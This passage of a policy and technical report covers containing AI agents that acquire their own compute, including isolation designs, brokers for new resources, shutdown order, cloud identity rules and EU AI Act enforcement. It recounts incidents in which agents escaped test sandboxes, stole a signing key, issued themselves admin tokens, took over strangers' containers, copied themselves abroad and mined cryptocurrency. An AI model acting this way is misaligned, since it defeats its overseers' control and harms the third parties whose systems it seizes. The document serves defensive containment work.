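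When the agent tries to call a cloud provider, its machine passes the request to the Airlock machine, which checks the destination and request type against the user's policy. The agent has only a dummy key, which the Airlock machine replaces with the real one if it approves the request. Before opening a new encrypted web connection, the Airlock machine also records it in an outside ledger where entries can be added but not changed. If the agent later took over the Airlock machine as well, it could add false entries but couldn't erase the true ones.

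Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent fully controls its own virtual machine and that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be helping it. They trust the processor, its firmware and the software in the Airlock machine. They don't try to prevent physical attacks, denial of service or the misuse of services that the policy permits. They reduce hidden signalling between the agent and the host but don't eliminate it.

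The exclusion of permitted services matters most when an agent provisions its own compute. If the policy allows the agent to create cloud servers, Airlock records the connection to the cloud provider, but the new server runs outside Airlock. With some providers, an operator could use the check on request types to let the agent list servers but not create them.

The researchers measured the cost on 12 agent tasks, running each six times:

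| | Without Airlock | With Airlock | With Airlock and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds (+7%) | 95.0 seconds (+11%) |

The agents spent most of this time waiting for the model, so the overall slowdown was smaller than the slowdown in local work, which went from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task. Bulk transfers between the two machines ran at less than half the speed of transfers within one machine. The comparison includes the guard's own computing needs, since both set-ups had three virtual processors in total and the Airlock machine took one of them. A job that kept all three processors busy would probably slow down more.

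When the researchers measured the design's performance, no commercial processor had the Arm hardware protection it requires, so they used a cheap development board that imitates the protection in software. The timings are therefore approximate, and the isolation has not been tested against an attack on hardware that has the protection built in.

### Reachable paths and observed traffic

An operator who watches a sandbox's traffic sees only the routes that agents have used so far. Takashita argues that containment should depend on every path that exists, and illustrates this with a network whose links change over time. Computers 0 and 1 are on one side of a boundary, and 2 and 3 are on the other. The network links 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 at even steps, and 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 at odd steps. A defender who inspects the network at an even step sees no link across the boundary and blocks nothing,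 yet a message can travel from 0 to 1 at that step and from 1 to 3 at the next.

In Takashita's larger version, with 16,384 computers, links cross the boundary at only one step in every 14. There are 8,192 links to block, but a defender who looks at a random moment sees none of them 93% of the time. Watching for *w* consecutive steps reveals them with probability *w*/14, so a defender must watch for seven steps to have an even chance of seeing them.

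OpenAI made a similar mistake with Artifactory. After OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, so the route looked closed. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again through the same server. Artifactory had never lost its internet access, so a path existed even when those attempts failed.

By this reasoning, an operator should assume that an agent can reach whatever its permitted services can reach. For an agent that is allowed to create servers, that includes every network a new server could join and everything its service identity could access.

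Takashita also tested the idea on software, planting eight holes in a trading program that was supposed to stop an AI component from placing orders. A check of which functions could lead to which others caught all eight, while the program's existing list of forbidden names caught two. One name on that list appeared nowhere in the code. But the check is only reliable for paths it can follow. On a second program, it at first found only 3 of 11 risky entry points because it couldn't follow one kind of call. Takashita wrote all the software involved.

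The main objection is that if every permitted service might be a way out, the operator can permit very little, and a coding agent that can't install packages is not much use. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought the most capable models might need a test environment with no outside connection. Even an offline laboratory has to bring software in and take results out, and malware can travel with those transfers, as Stuxnet did when it reached isolated industrial systems on removable media. But the operator chooses when the transfers happen and can inspect each one.

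### Shutting down an agent that has created other things

Suppose an agent has created a cloud server, issued itself a new credential and started two sub-agents when a monitor raises an alarm. The server is the most visible and expensive of these, so responders might delete it first. But either sub-agent could use the credential to create another server. If each sub-agent can start a server every two minutes and one responder takes five minutes to find and delete one, the sub-agents start five servers for every one deleted. After half an hour there would be 24 more servers than at the start.

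A safer order is:

1. Block new creation. A deny policy should cover servers, credentials and scheduled jobs for every identity the agents might use, and the harness should refuse new sub-agents. The existing server keeps running, but the list of things to find stops growing.
2. Stop inference for all three agents together. If only the parent stops, the sub-agents may carry on without it.
3. Revoke the credentials that responders already know about, beginning with any that can issue others.
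4. Take an inventory. Responders can search the control plane's records for everything the agent's identity created, then for everything those resources created in turn. The harness's records should identify the sub-agents. Responders then revoke any further credentials they find.
5. Disconnect the server from the network, copy its disk and memory, and delete it.
6. Repeat the inventory, because the first one may have missed something.

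The July incident supports several of these choices. The stolen signing key let agents issue themselves new administrator tokens at any time, so they didn't need to leave a program running on Artifactory. Deleting the 22 administrator accounts they had created would have achieved little while the key still worked. Copying files before deleting them also helped. Responders had preserved files from an outside storage account, and these contained the Hugging Face credentials that led OpenAI to connect the two incidents.

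The inventory is much easier if the agent has its own service identity. If it uses an employee's identity, a search also returns the employee's servers, and someone has to separate the two sets by hand during an emergency.

Expiring leases limit how long a resource missing from the inventory can run. A leased resource shuts down at a set time unless a program outside the agent's control renews the lease, perhaps after checking that the approved task is still open. With a one-hour lease, a forgotten server lasts at most an hour after its last renewal. By contrast, on 9 July OpenAI's agents got Artifactory to issue them access tokens valid for a year, though without administrator rights. A lease fails if the agent can renew it or if it is enforced only by a timer on a server the agent controls.

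Leases can also interrupt legitimate work. A ten-day training job with one-hour leases needs 240 renewals. If each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing, the job has about a 21% chance of losing its lease. An operator could retry failed renewals, or let an expired lease cut off the server's credentials and network access first and delete the server later.

### When several layers fail together

OpenAI's August report calls for overlapping, independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them. This works much less well if agents can share what they find. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents behind two layers of controls, and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating each layer. If every agent works alone, the chance that any gets through both layers is about 0.02%. If the first agent through a layer tells the others how, the chance that at least one gets through is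 about 86% for each layer and 75% for both.

Stopping unauthorised communication therefore prevents cheating and preserves the value of every other layer. This is why the communication across isolated tasks in OpenAI's October test is as worrying as the escapes.

Layers can also fail together for more ordinary reasons. Two firewalls provide little more protection than one if the same cloud credential can edit both, and a flaw in a hypervisor affects every virtual machine running on it. Airlock similarly relies on the same firmware to protect both of its machines.

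### Machines in other people's accounts

An operator's policies and leases don't apply to machines that belong to someone else. In July, OpenAI could stop the model from sending more commands to outside machines, but it couldn't delete a program there without the owner's help. The agents had left one on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds.

The operator therefore has to work out whose machines the agents used and warn the owners quickly. OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. A less watchful owner would have left that program running for the whole week.

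If agents have copied a credential elsewhere, the operator has to replace it, because deleting a known copy doesn't show that no others exist. In July, for example, agents sent Artifactory's signing key to an outside site.

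## Proposals to authorise each resource an agent acquires

Once an agent has used a new machine, responders have to find the machine, stop it and revoke any credentials that came with it. An operator could avoid much of this work by checking each new resource before the agent can use it. Zhu and Wang published a detailed design for such a check in September 2026. By then, agents could already buy servers and open accounts with little human involvement.

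### Agents as customers

Stripe Projects, which agents use to open the Cloudflare accounts described earlier, covers more than 60 providers of hosting, databases, email and other services. Stripe reports that agents make 70% of the resource requests it receives through its command-line tool.

In Cloudflare's description of a purchase, the agent requests a catalogue and picks a service. Stripe vouches for the identity of the user, who has already signed in, and Cloudflare opens an account if the user doesn't have one. Stripe also sends Cloudflare a payment token, which Cloudflare can charge without the agent seeing a card number. The user still has to accept Cloudflare's terms of service.

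The agent ends up with a working credential for the account. Stripe's tool keeps an encrypted copy and writes the credential in plain text to a file in the project folder. Other users of the computer can't read the file, but an agent running as the file's owner normally can.

By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. Stripe enforces the limit separately for each provider, so an agent that uses three can spend $300 a month, and one that uses all 60 can spend $6,000. Kernel, a company that sells through Stripe Projects, gives the usual default as $50 and says that charges above the limit fail. The command that changes the limit is part of the same tool the agent uses to buy things, so an operator should make sure the agent can't run it.

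Conway Research designed Automaton, an open-source agent, to pay for its own servers. Its creator, Sigil, says, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, Automaton monitors the balance of its digital wallet, conserves resources when the balance runs low and stops at zero. It rents Linux servers from a marketplace called Conway Cloud, and no person has to open an account or approve the purchase. It can also start child agents in new sandboxes and fund them, so a child with its own money could keep running after its parent's wallet is empty and the parent has stopped.

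### What a signed mandate proves

Merchants need assurance that a user authorised what an agent is buying. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, provides it through mandates, digitally signed records of the user's authority. AP2 has a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money, and either side can use them as evidence in a dispute. UCP (2026), the specification of a shopping protocol that works with AP2, requires the checkout mandate to contain the full terms of sale, including the merchant's signature, so that neither side can plausibly claim the terms were different.

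AP2 lets an agent make a purchase while the user is absent. The user first signs an open mandate that sets constraints. The agent later assembles an order, the merchant signs it, and the agent selects a mandate whose constraints the order meets.

Suppose a user signs an open mandate for one small server costing up to $20, and the agent buys one for $12. The mandates prove that the user authorised this kind of purchase, that the merchant offered these terms and that the payment belongs to this order. They cover the server's service identity only if the terms include it, and even then the mandate records what the merchant agreed to deliver, which may differ from what arrived.

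Zhu and Wang list 39 pieces of information that a system might need before it lets an agent use a new resource. In their analysis, AP2's records supply eight of them, the provider has to supply another 13, and the operator's own system has to work out the remaining 18.

### From request to use in six steps

Zhu and Wang's design puts a trusted program, the broker, between the agent and the provider. The operator signs a set of limits for the task, called an envelope. If the agent wants the $12 server to read one storage folder, the request goes through six steps:

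1. Propose: The broker checks that the envelope allows this provider and purpose, and records exactly what the agent asked for.
2. Reserve: The broker sets aside the $12 so that the agent can't also spend it on something else.
3. Dispatch: The broker saves the order and sends it to the provider with a unique key. If the connection fails, the broker repeats the order with the same key, so the provider can recognise the repeat and not create a second server.
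4. Quarantine: The provider delivers the server to the broker, which keeps the agent away from it. The provider could create the server switched off, for example, or with no network connection.
5. Resolve: The broker asks the provider what the server can actually do, including which identity it has, which networks it can reach and whether its access can be passed on. Where the provider's answer is incomplete, the broker assumes the most powerful server consistent with the evidence. If it can't establish a safe upper limit, the server stays in quarantine.
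6. Activate: The broker considers the server together with everything else the agent holds. If the combination fits the envelope, the broker records the server as active, after repeating its checks in case something has changed.

The agent gets a non-exportable handle instead of the server's credential. The handle is a reference that works only through a second broker. Before every action, this broker checks that the server, the envelope and the agent's authority are still valid, then issues a single-use permit. The permit must expire the moment the action takes effect, so that nothing can change between the check and the action.

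An agent could copy the handle to an outside website, but the copy would not work there. The signing key that OpenAI's agents sent out in July, by contrast, worked for anyone who held it.

### Three purchases that fit the budget

Zhu and Wang's earlier example, a supposedly read-only server that arrives with an administrator's credential, passes every check on payment and delivery. The broker finds the credential at the resolve step, and the server stays in quarantine. Quarantine protects the operator's other systems, but the provider has delivered the server and may keep charging for it until somebody deletes it.

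Zhu and Wang prove that a check using only transaction records cannot reliably distinguish safe resources from dangerous ones. Two servers can have identical orders, prices, mandates and receipts even though one is read-only and the other has administrator rights. The check must give the same answer for both, so it either blocks the safe server or admits the dangerous one.

Even a budget of one cent would not block the four free workers, which are enrolled under aliases although the operator allows only one. Under Zhu and Wang's design, the broker first traces all four aliases to the same owner. It then activates one worker and leaves the other three in quarantine, because a second would exceed the limit. Starting again under a new grant from the operator would not reset the count, because the broker adds up everything held under the same issuer, owner and policy version.

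A refund restores an agent's budget without removing what the agent bought. An agent with $20 could buy ten $20 credentials in turn, getting a refund after each of the first nine. It would then have ten working credentials, but its net spending would be only $20. The broker therefore tracks payment and authority separately. If the envelope allows one credential, the second stays in quarantine until the provider confirms that the first no longer works.

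The broker doesn't accept the agent's claim or the deletion of a local copy as proof of this. Local files are unreliable evidence. In Stripe Projects, for example, removing a service deletes the resource at the provider but leaves its old credentials in the project's files.

### Limits on everything the agent holds

Some combinations of abilities are dangerous even if each ability is acceptable alone. An operator might let an agent read confidential files or publish to the internet, but not both. A list of permitted abilities can't express this rule, because reading and publishing would both be on the list. Zhu and Wang represent the task as a graph that connects each resource to the grant, purchase or earlier resource it came from. The envelope applies to the whole graph, so it can limit the number of descendants, forbid an agent from passing on its access, or exclude particular pairs of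 abilities.

Every such limit must be "downward closed", which means that removing resources or narrowing their powers never breaks it. "At most one worker" qualifies, since removing a worker can't put the agent over the limit. An operator can therefore shut down any part of the graph in an emergency without first checking that the rest is allowed.

The condition also excludes some useful rules, such as "every worker must have a running monitor", which isn't downward closed because removing the monitor violates the rule. An operator would have to enforce that rule separately, for instance by making the broker check for the monitor before each of the worker's actions.

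### Eight guarantees and their assumptions

In general, no algorithm can decide whether a set of access rules could ever let somebody gain a particular right. Zhu and Wang avoid this problem by covering only registered types of resource with finite rules that a program can check. For these, they prove eight properties:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quarantine gives no authority | Paying for, receiving or inspecting a resource never makes it usable |
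| Backed activation | Every usable resource traces back to exactly one current grant |
| No amplification | The agent's active resources never exceed the envelope |
| No evasion by splitting | Dividing an order among aliases, retries or descendants doesn't get more through |
| Crash safety | One delivery can't become two active resources, even after a crash and restart |
| Refunds free no capacity | Getting money back doesn't make room for another resource |
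| Old permits expire | A change of policy, identity or resource cancels earlier permissions |
| Confined effects | Every action comes from an active resource and stays within its limits |

The proofs rest on 11 assumptions, and four of the eight properties need all of them. All eight properties need complete mediation, meaning that every acquisition and every protected action goes through a broker. They also need storage that saves each change completely or not at all.

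Several of the remaining assumptions are hard to meet in practice. The resolve step must never underestimate what a resource can do, and the broker must be able to link aliases to their true owner. The provider must attach the order's key to its receipt and report reliably whether an interrupted order went through.

### Sixty constructed cases and a Docker trial

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on five kinds of resource: paid services, usage allowances, computing environments, credentials and child agents. For each kind they wrote four safe sequences of events and eight unsafe ones. Their program accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 of them at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 when the agent tried to act. A separately written checker gave the same result for every sequence.

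Zhu and Wang also ran six simpler checks, including one on the amount spent and one on the mandate. Each check accepted all 60 sequences, but Zhu and Wang had built the unsafe sequences to satisfy those checks, so the result is weak evidence about real budget or payment systems.

A further trial used Docker, common software for running containers, and sent requests through parts of two real coding agents, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Each agent was tested on one safe case and eight unsafe ones. Both safe cases ran to completion. The broker stopped all 16 unsafe ones, six before Docker had created anything and ten after Docker had created a container but before the unauthorised start. Two of those ten tried to reuse the approval for an earlier, legitimate start.

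These results show that the program follows its own rules, which is a useful check on such a complicated design. They can't be used to estimate how often it would fail in a live cloud, because Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the attacks. No language model chose the requests, so the trial didn't test the broker against an agent looking for a way around it. The trial also involved no payments, online accounts or cloud servers.

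A cloud would be harder in other ways too. Docker reports a local container's settings almost at once, but what a cloud server can actually do may depend on roles and policies defined elsewhere in the organisation. The broker and the provider also keep separate records, so if the broker crashed after the provider had started a server, their records could differ on whether it was running. The trial with Docker didn't resolve this problem.

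Speed probably isn't an obstacle. A complete sequence took a median of two milliseconds on an Apple laptop chip, excluding disk, network and provider delays, and creating a cloud server takes far longer.

### Proof-carrying contracts

A check before purchase can keep an operator from paying for a server that would stay in quarantine. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes such a check. The agent must attach to each tool call a mathematical proof that the call can't break an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock (not the Imperial College and Microsoft design of the same name) checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Most of the work falls to the agent, because a proof may be difficult to find but is easy to check.

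In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may spend up to €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the hotel has no rating, so there is no valid proof that the booking is allowed and the Airlock blocks it. Later, a hidden instruction in an email causes the agent to try to send the passport to another address, which the Airlock also blocks. The Airlock doesn't have to recognise the agent's bias or the malicious email to block these actions. Once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, the Airlock releases the €300 fee.

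The same method could apply to buying compute. A contract might require that every server the agent creates has read-only access. Before buying a server, the agent would have to prove that this holds for every result the provider might return. If the provider sometimes attaches a powerful default identity, the agent couldn't prove this for a request that didn't specify an identity, but it could for one that named a read-only identity.

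The proof depends on a formal description of what each tool can do. If the description states that the provider always honours the requested identity, but the provider fails to do so, the agent could have a valid proof and still receive a server with administrator rights. Zhu and Wang's broker would catch this because it inspects the real server. The two methods would work well together, since the proof would prevent wasteful purchases and the inspection would catch errors in the description.

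Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for any agent, including a malicious one, as long as the Airlock, its proof checker and the tool descriptions are sound. They develop the method for one agent under one contract. A contract could restrict the call that creates a sub-agent, but the guarantee wouldn't automatically cover what the sub-agent then did on another machine.

### Verifiable agent insurance

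Neither method helps someone an agent has already harmed. Compensation currently depends on human review and on contracts that favour the seller. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to 12 months of fees, with some exceptions.

Under their proposal, the company that provides an agent makes specific promises about its behaviour and deposits money to back them. For example, the company might promise that the agent will pay only approved merchants, and deposit one unit of the cryptocurrency ether to cover ten claims of 0.1 units each. The harness records each tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record so far. If the user reports a breach, an independent verifier compares the record with the fingerprints and checks whether the agent broke the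 promise. A provider that fails to produce the record within three days loses the claim, which gives it a strong reason to keep good logs.

Hua and colleagues tested the checks on three sets of agent tasks. The checks detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6%). In a test where attackers tried to redirect payments and messages, the checks caught 93% of violations by comparing recipients with a list. They caught only 18% in a customer-service test, where agents had to get the user's consent and follow detailed rules. After the researchers changed the harness to record consent and similar facts in a fixed format, the checks caught 60% in the customer-service test and 79.8% overall.

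The checks also wrongly flagged 20 of the 298 runs that had no violation. At that rate, about 67 of every 1,000 sessions without violations would qualify for an undeserved payout, although users might not claim for all of them.

The main limitation is that a harness can record that an agent ran a shell command and whether the user approved it, but not everything the command did. ROME is an Alibaba-affiliated agent whose activity coincided with cryptocurrency mining. According to Hua and colleagues, a check against a promise that listed permitted hosts could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that recorded the destination, but not if it had opened it inside a shell command. The check would also have missed the use of GPUs for mining unless the agent had started the mining through a recorded tool call. Coding agents normally do this sort of work on the command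 line, so insurance of this kind would probably have paid nothing.

A list of permitted hosts would also have missed the OpenAI agents' message board, because the agents were allowed to use Artifactory. A promise that they would only read from it could have worked. But payouts go to parties registered for the session, usually the user, so a stranger whose servers an agent had taken over would normally have no claim.

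The table compares how the three proposals would handle some of the problems above, assuming the operator has written suitable rules:

| | Zhu and Wang's broker | Proof-carrying contracts | Agent insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts | After delivery, before first use | Before the purchase | After a user reports a breach |
| Server with administrator rights | Stays in quarantine | Airlock refuses the order if this result is possible | Pays if the log records the server's rights |
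| More free workers than allowed | Extra workers stay in quarantine | Airlock refuses the extra orders | Pays if the log records each worker |
| Server ordered inside a shell command | Not covered | Blocked if the Airlock is the only way out | Usually missed |

### What operators and providers would have to do

Each proposal works only if the agent can't bypass it. Zhu and Wang's guarantees don't cover commands in a general shell or direct network access, yet most coding agents have at least a shell. In July, OpenAI's agents found other people's credentials online and took over a container that accepted requests without a login. The agents didn't buy anything, so a broker that handled purchases would have had nothing to inspect.

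An operator could let the agent keep its shell but run it in a sandbox with no real credentials and no exit except through the broker. These proposals therefore depend on strong isolation. Even then, a broker that checks new resources wouldn't stop an agent from misusing GPUs that the operator had already given it, as happened with ROME.

Providers would also have to deliver resources to a broker, describe each resource's powers in full and confirm when they had destroyed it. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published specifications and other public sources for the 39 pieces of information on their list. The information was unavailable in 1,230 of 1,248 cases, and no source was complete. This is partly because the sources had other purposes, but providers would still have to add a great deal.

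Stripe Projects doesn't currently meet the design's requirements, because it puts working credentials where the agent can read them. But it already stores those credentials centrally, so it might be able to keep them there and issue handles instead. Commercial pressure works against such restrictions. Cloudflare, for example, advertises that an agent can go from no account to a working website without any manual setup. Governments may require identity checks on customers, but these wouldn't be a substitute, because they establish who is buying a server and not what it can do.

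Usability may be the hardest problem. Someone has to write the envelope, contract or promises for each kind of task and update them as providers change their products. If the rules are too strict, the agent will keep failing at legitimate work, and a busy operator may then allow everything, just as some operators give an agent permission to use every service account in a project. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates for common tasks such as payments and bookings. Templates would probably suit compute as well, because many tasks need just one small server with a narrow identity, a short lifetime and no right to create others.

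An operator can get some of the benefit without waiting for providers. A small program outside the agent's control could hold the cloud credential and accept only a few types of request. After creating a server, the program would read back the server's identity and network settings and give the agent access only if they matched the request. This approach lacks most of Zhu and Wang's guarantees, but it would have detected the analyst's server with the Editor role.

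## Duties of cloud providers and governments

Even an operator that checks every server its agent orders can't check the ones the agent gets by other means. If an agent uses a stranger's account or opens a new one, the company that owns the hardware may be the only party able to see the machine and turn it off. Several proposals would require providers to do this, but few are law, and most are aimed at foreign hackers or rival governments.

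### What a provider can see

An operator knows its agent's task and can read the agent's transcript. A cloud provider normally can see neither, but it knows who opened each account, from which network address and with what payment method. It can also measure how heavily each GPU is used and see where the traffic goes.

A provider can compare the accounts of customers who share its hardware. Suppose ten new accounts in different names pay from the same digital wallet, start identical servers within an hour and exchange traffic all day. Each account looks ordinary on its own, but one customer probably owns all ten. Zhu and Wang's broker needs this kind of information to trace several aliases to one owner.

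Unusual GPU use is a weaker clue because a GPU mining cryptocurrency can look as busy as one training a model, as in the Alibaba case. Providers also cannot read the memory of confidential virtual machines. Automated requests are weak evidence too, since ordinary customers' scripts send them routinely.

### Checking who the customer is

In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out the computing power needed for the most advanced AI verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Checking only customers who rent that much computing power would keep the cost down, but it would not cover the single GPU on which Qwen3.6 27B copied itself in the Palisade tests.

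The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would require American cloud infrastructure providers to run Customer Identification Programs and make sure their foreign resellers do too. BIS wanted to stop foreign hackers from using American clouds. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* adds that the Commerce Secretary could impose "special measures", such as prohibitions on particular foreign customers or jurisdictions.

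The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers isn't law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). That entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, which covers events up to January 2026, also describes the final rule as pending. Comments closed in April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. Providers would have a year to comply, so even a final rule issued in December 2026 wouldn't bind them until December 2027.

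Identity checks would help against some ways of getting a machine and not others:

| How the agent gets the machine | Effect of an identity check at sign-up |
|---|---|
| Opens an account in a false name | May block it |
| Opens an account for a genuine user | Records who is responsible |
| Uses a stolen key | None, because the key's owner has already passed |
| Takes over another customer's container | None, for the same reason |
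| Starts a job in its developer's own data centre | None, because nobody signs up |

A weak check may only delay an agent. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, classes Mythos 5's behaviour in the PyPI case as unauthorised resource acquisition. An agent looking for a server needs only one cloud provider that doesn't check identities, just as Mythos 5 needed only one email provider it could use without buying a phone number. An American rule wouldn't reach an independent provider in Finland or India, two of the countries to which Qwen copied itself in the Palisade experiment.

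Identity checks would cost small providers more per customer. If a checking programme has fixed costs of $100,000 a year and each check costs $2, a provider checking a million customers pays $2.10 for each, while one checking a thousand pays $102. Some small providers might stop accepting foreign customers, which would leave more of the market to the largest clouds. Every provider would also hold identity records that thieves could steal and use to pass checks elsewhere. A provider could reduce that risk by having a specialist verify customers and keeping only the results.

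### Identifiers for agents

An identity check ties an account to a person, but one person may run hundreds of agents through that account. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving individual instances of AI systems their own identifiers. For cloud purchases, the operator could register with an issuer, which would sign a credential for each agent. The agent would present the credential when it ordered a server, and any sub-agent would get a credential that named its parent. If the server were later used in an attack, the provider could ask the issuer who was responsible.

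The issuer could give the provider a pseudonym for the operator and reveal the operator's name only after a justified complaint. This would protect users' privacy better than giving every provider a passport scan. The issuer would still have a record of which services each person's agents used, unless the system prevented it from seeing those requests.

An agent that wants to avoid attention can omit its identifier and behave like a person's script. In July, Hugging Face could use the address of OpenAI's server as a crude identifier until agents switched to the Modal container. Identifiers are therefore most useful for agents that stay within their permissions but make mistakes, such as the one that ran up the DN42 bill. To restrict agents that omit their identifiers, providers would have to refuse anonymous automated requests, which would break much ordinary software.

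Standards bodies have only begun to work on this. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents. The paper proposed a demonstration project and placed no requirements on providers. The security non-profit OWASP lists "unbounded consumption" among its ten main risks for applications built on language models and recommends rate limits and quotas. That advice is sensible, but it mainly protects an application from its users and gives operators no guidance on how many servers an agent should be able to create.

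### Reporting and shutdown channels

Governments could also require providers to report customers that appear to be agents running without a responsible person, but false alarms would be a problem. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of which are such agents. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one honest customer in 200 would produce about 5,090 reports, of which fewer than 2% would be correct. Automatic suspension would cut off about 5,000 honest customers to stop 90 agents. A more reasonable rule would have the provider ask flagged customers to confirm that they know about their machines, and report only those who can't.

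A shutdown channel is for when somebody already knows there is a problem. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each needed information or help from the other. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. With agreed contacts at both companies and a standard way to share network addresses and times, they might have made the connection before 20 July.

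Providers and developers would have to settle the details of shutdown requests beforehand. An attacker could pose as OpenAI and ask Modal to shut down a rival's servers, so the provider should accept requests only from registered contacts. It should also disconnect the machine and copy its disk before deleting anything, and give the customer a quick way to appeal.

The case for such a channel is strongest when an agent runs an open model on rented GPUs, because no AI company can stop the inference.

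After an incident, outsiders need enough detail to protect themselves. IST found that the 2026 disclosures varied widely and asked what a standard form should contain. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. If agents provisioned their own compute, a useful form would list every outside machine and account they used, with dates, so the owners could search their own records.

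### Renting chips from abroad

Another American bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences for remote access to controlled items, including advanced chips used through the cloud, and penalise violations. The United States restricts exports of these chips, but BIS doesn't treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026.

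The Senate hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, as far as public sources show. Latham & Watkins described the bill as awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported on 30 July that it was still moving through Congress. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

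The bill addresses access from abroad, not agents. It might still lead providers to learn more about who rents their best GPUs, because they can't enforce a licence without knowing who the customer is. VOVE ID, which sells identity checks, says BIS had added such checks to its licence conditions for advanced AI chips by January 2026. Neither measure would do much to contain an agent that needs only a cheap server with no controlled chip.

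### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's binding rules apply to developers of AI models, not to cloud providers as such. The strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes any model has if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and report serious incidents.

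A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories have to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, test the model against that limit, and hold it back or add safeguards if the risk is too high.

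The code also gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. This deadline wouldn't have shortened the week in July when OpenAI didn't know of its model's involvement. The code also doesn't limit how many machines or sub-agents an agent may start.

The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. By 9 September it had sent its first reported requests for information, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), though it didn't name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's intrusions. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. The requests cover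 security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Security includes whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The European Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

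### The argument over the research exemption

Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for these purposes before release (see the copy of the text in SpringLex's *Preamble Recitals*). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. According to the same article, an unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but considered it enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

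Stanciuc's article describes another route, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act partly supports this, because developers of systemic-risk models must consider risks from a model's development as well as from its use. But that duty applies only if the model counts as general-purpose. The Commission therefore seems to have a better case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to the public, than over the unreleased research model that powered most of the agents in the attack.

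The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company planned to test its agents on third parties' servers.

If the exemption covers escapes, the models with the fewest safeguards will get the least oversight. If it doesn't, developers may have less reason to search old test records and publish what they find, as Anthropic did. The Commission could limit that effect by penalising poor containment and late reporting more heavily than incidents a company finds and discloses promptly. It would also need enough staff to judge containment; 40 of the 140 people in its AI Office work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

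### Liability to strangers

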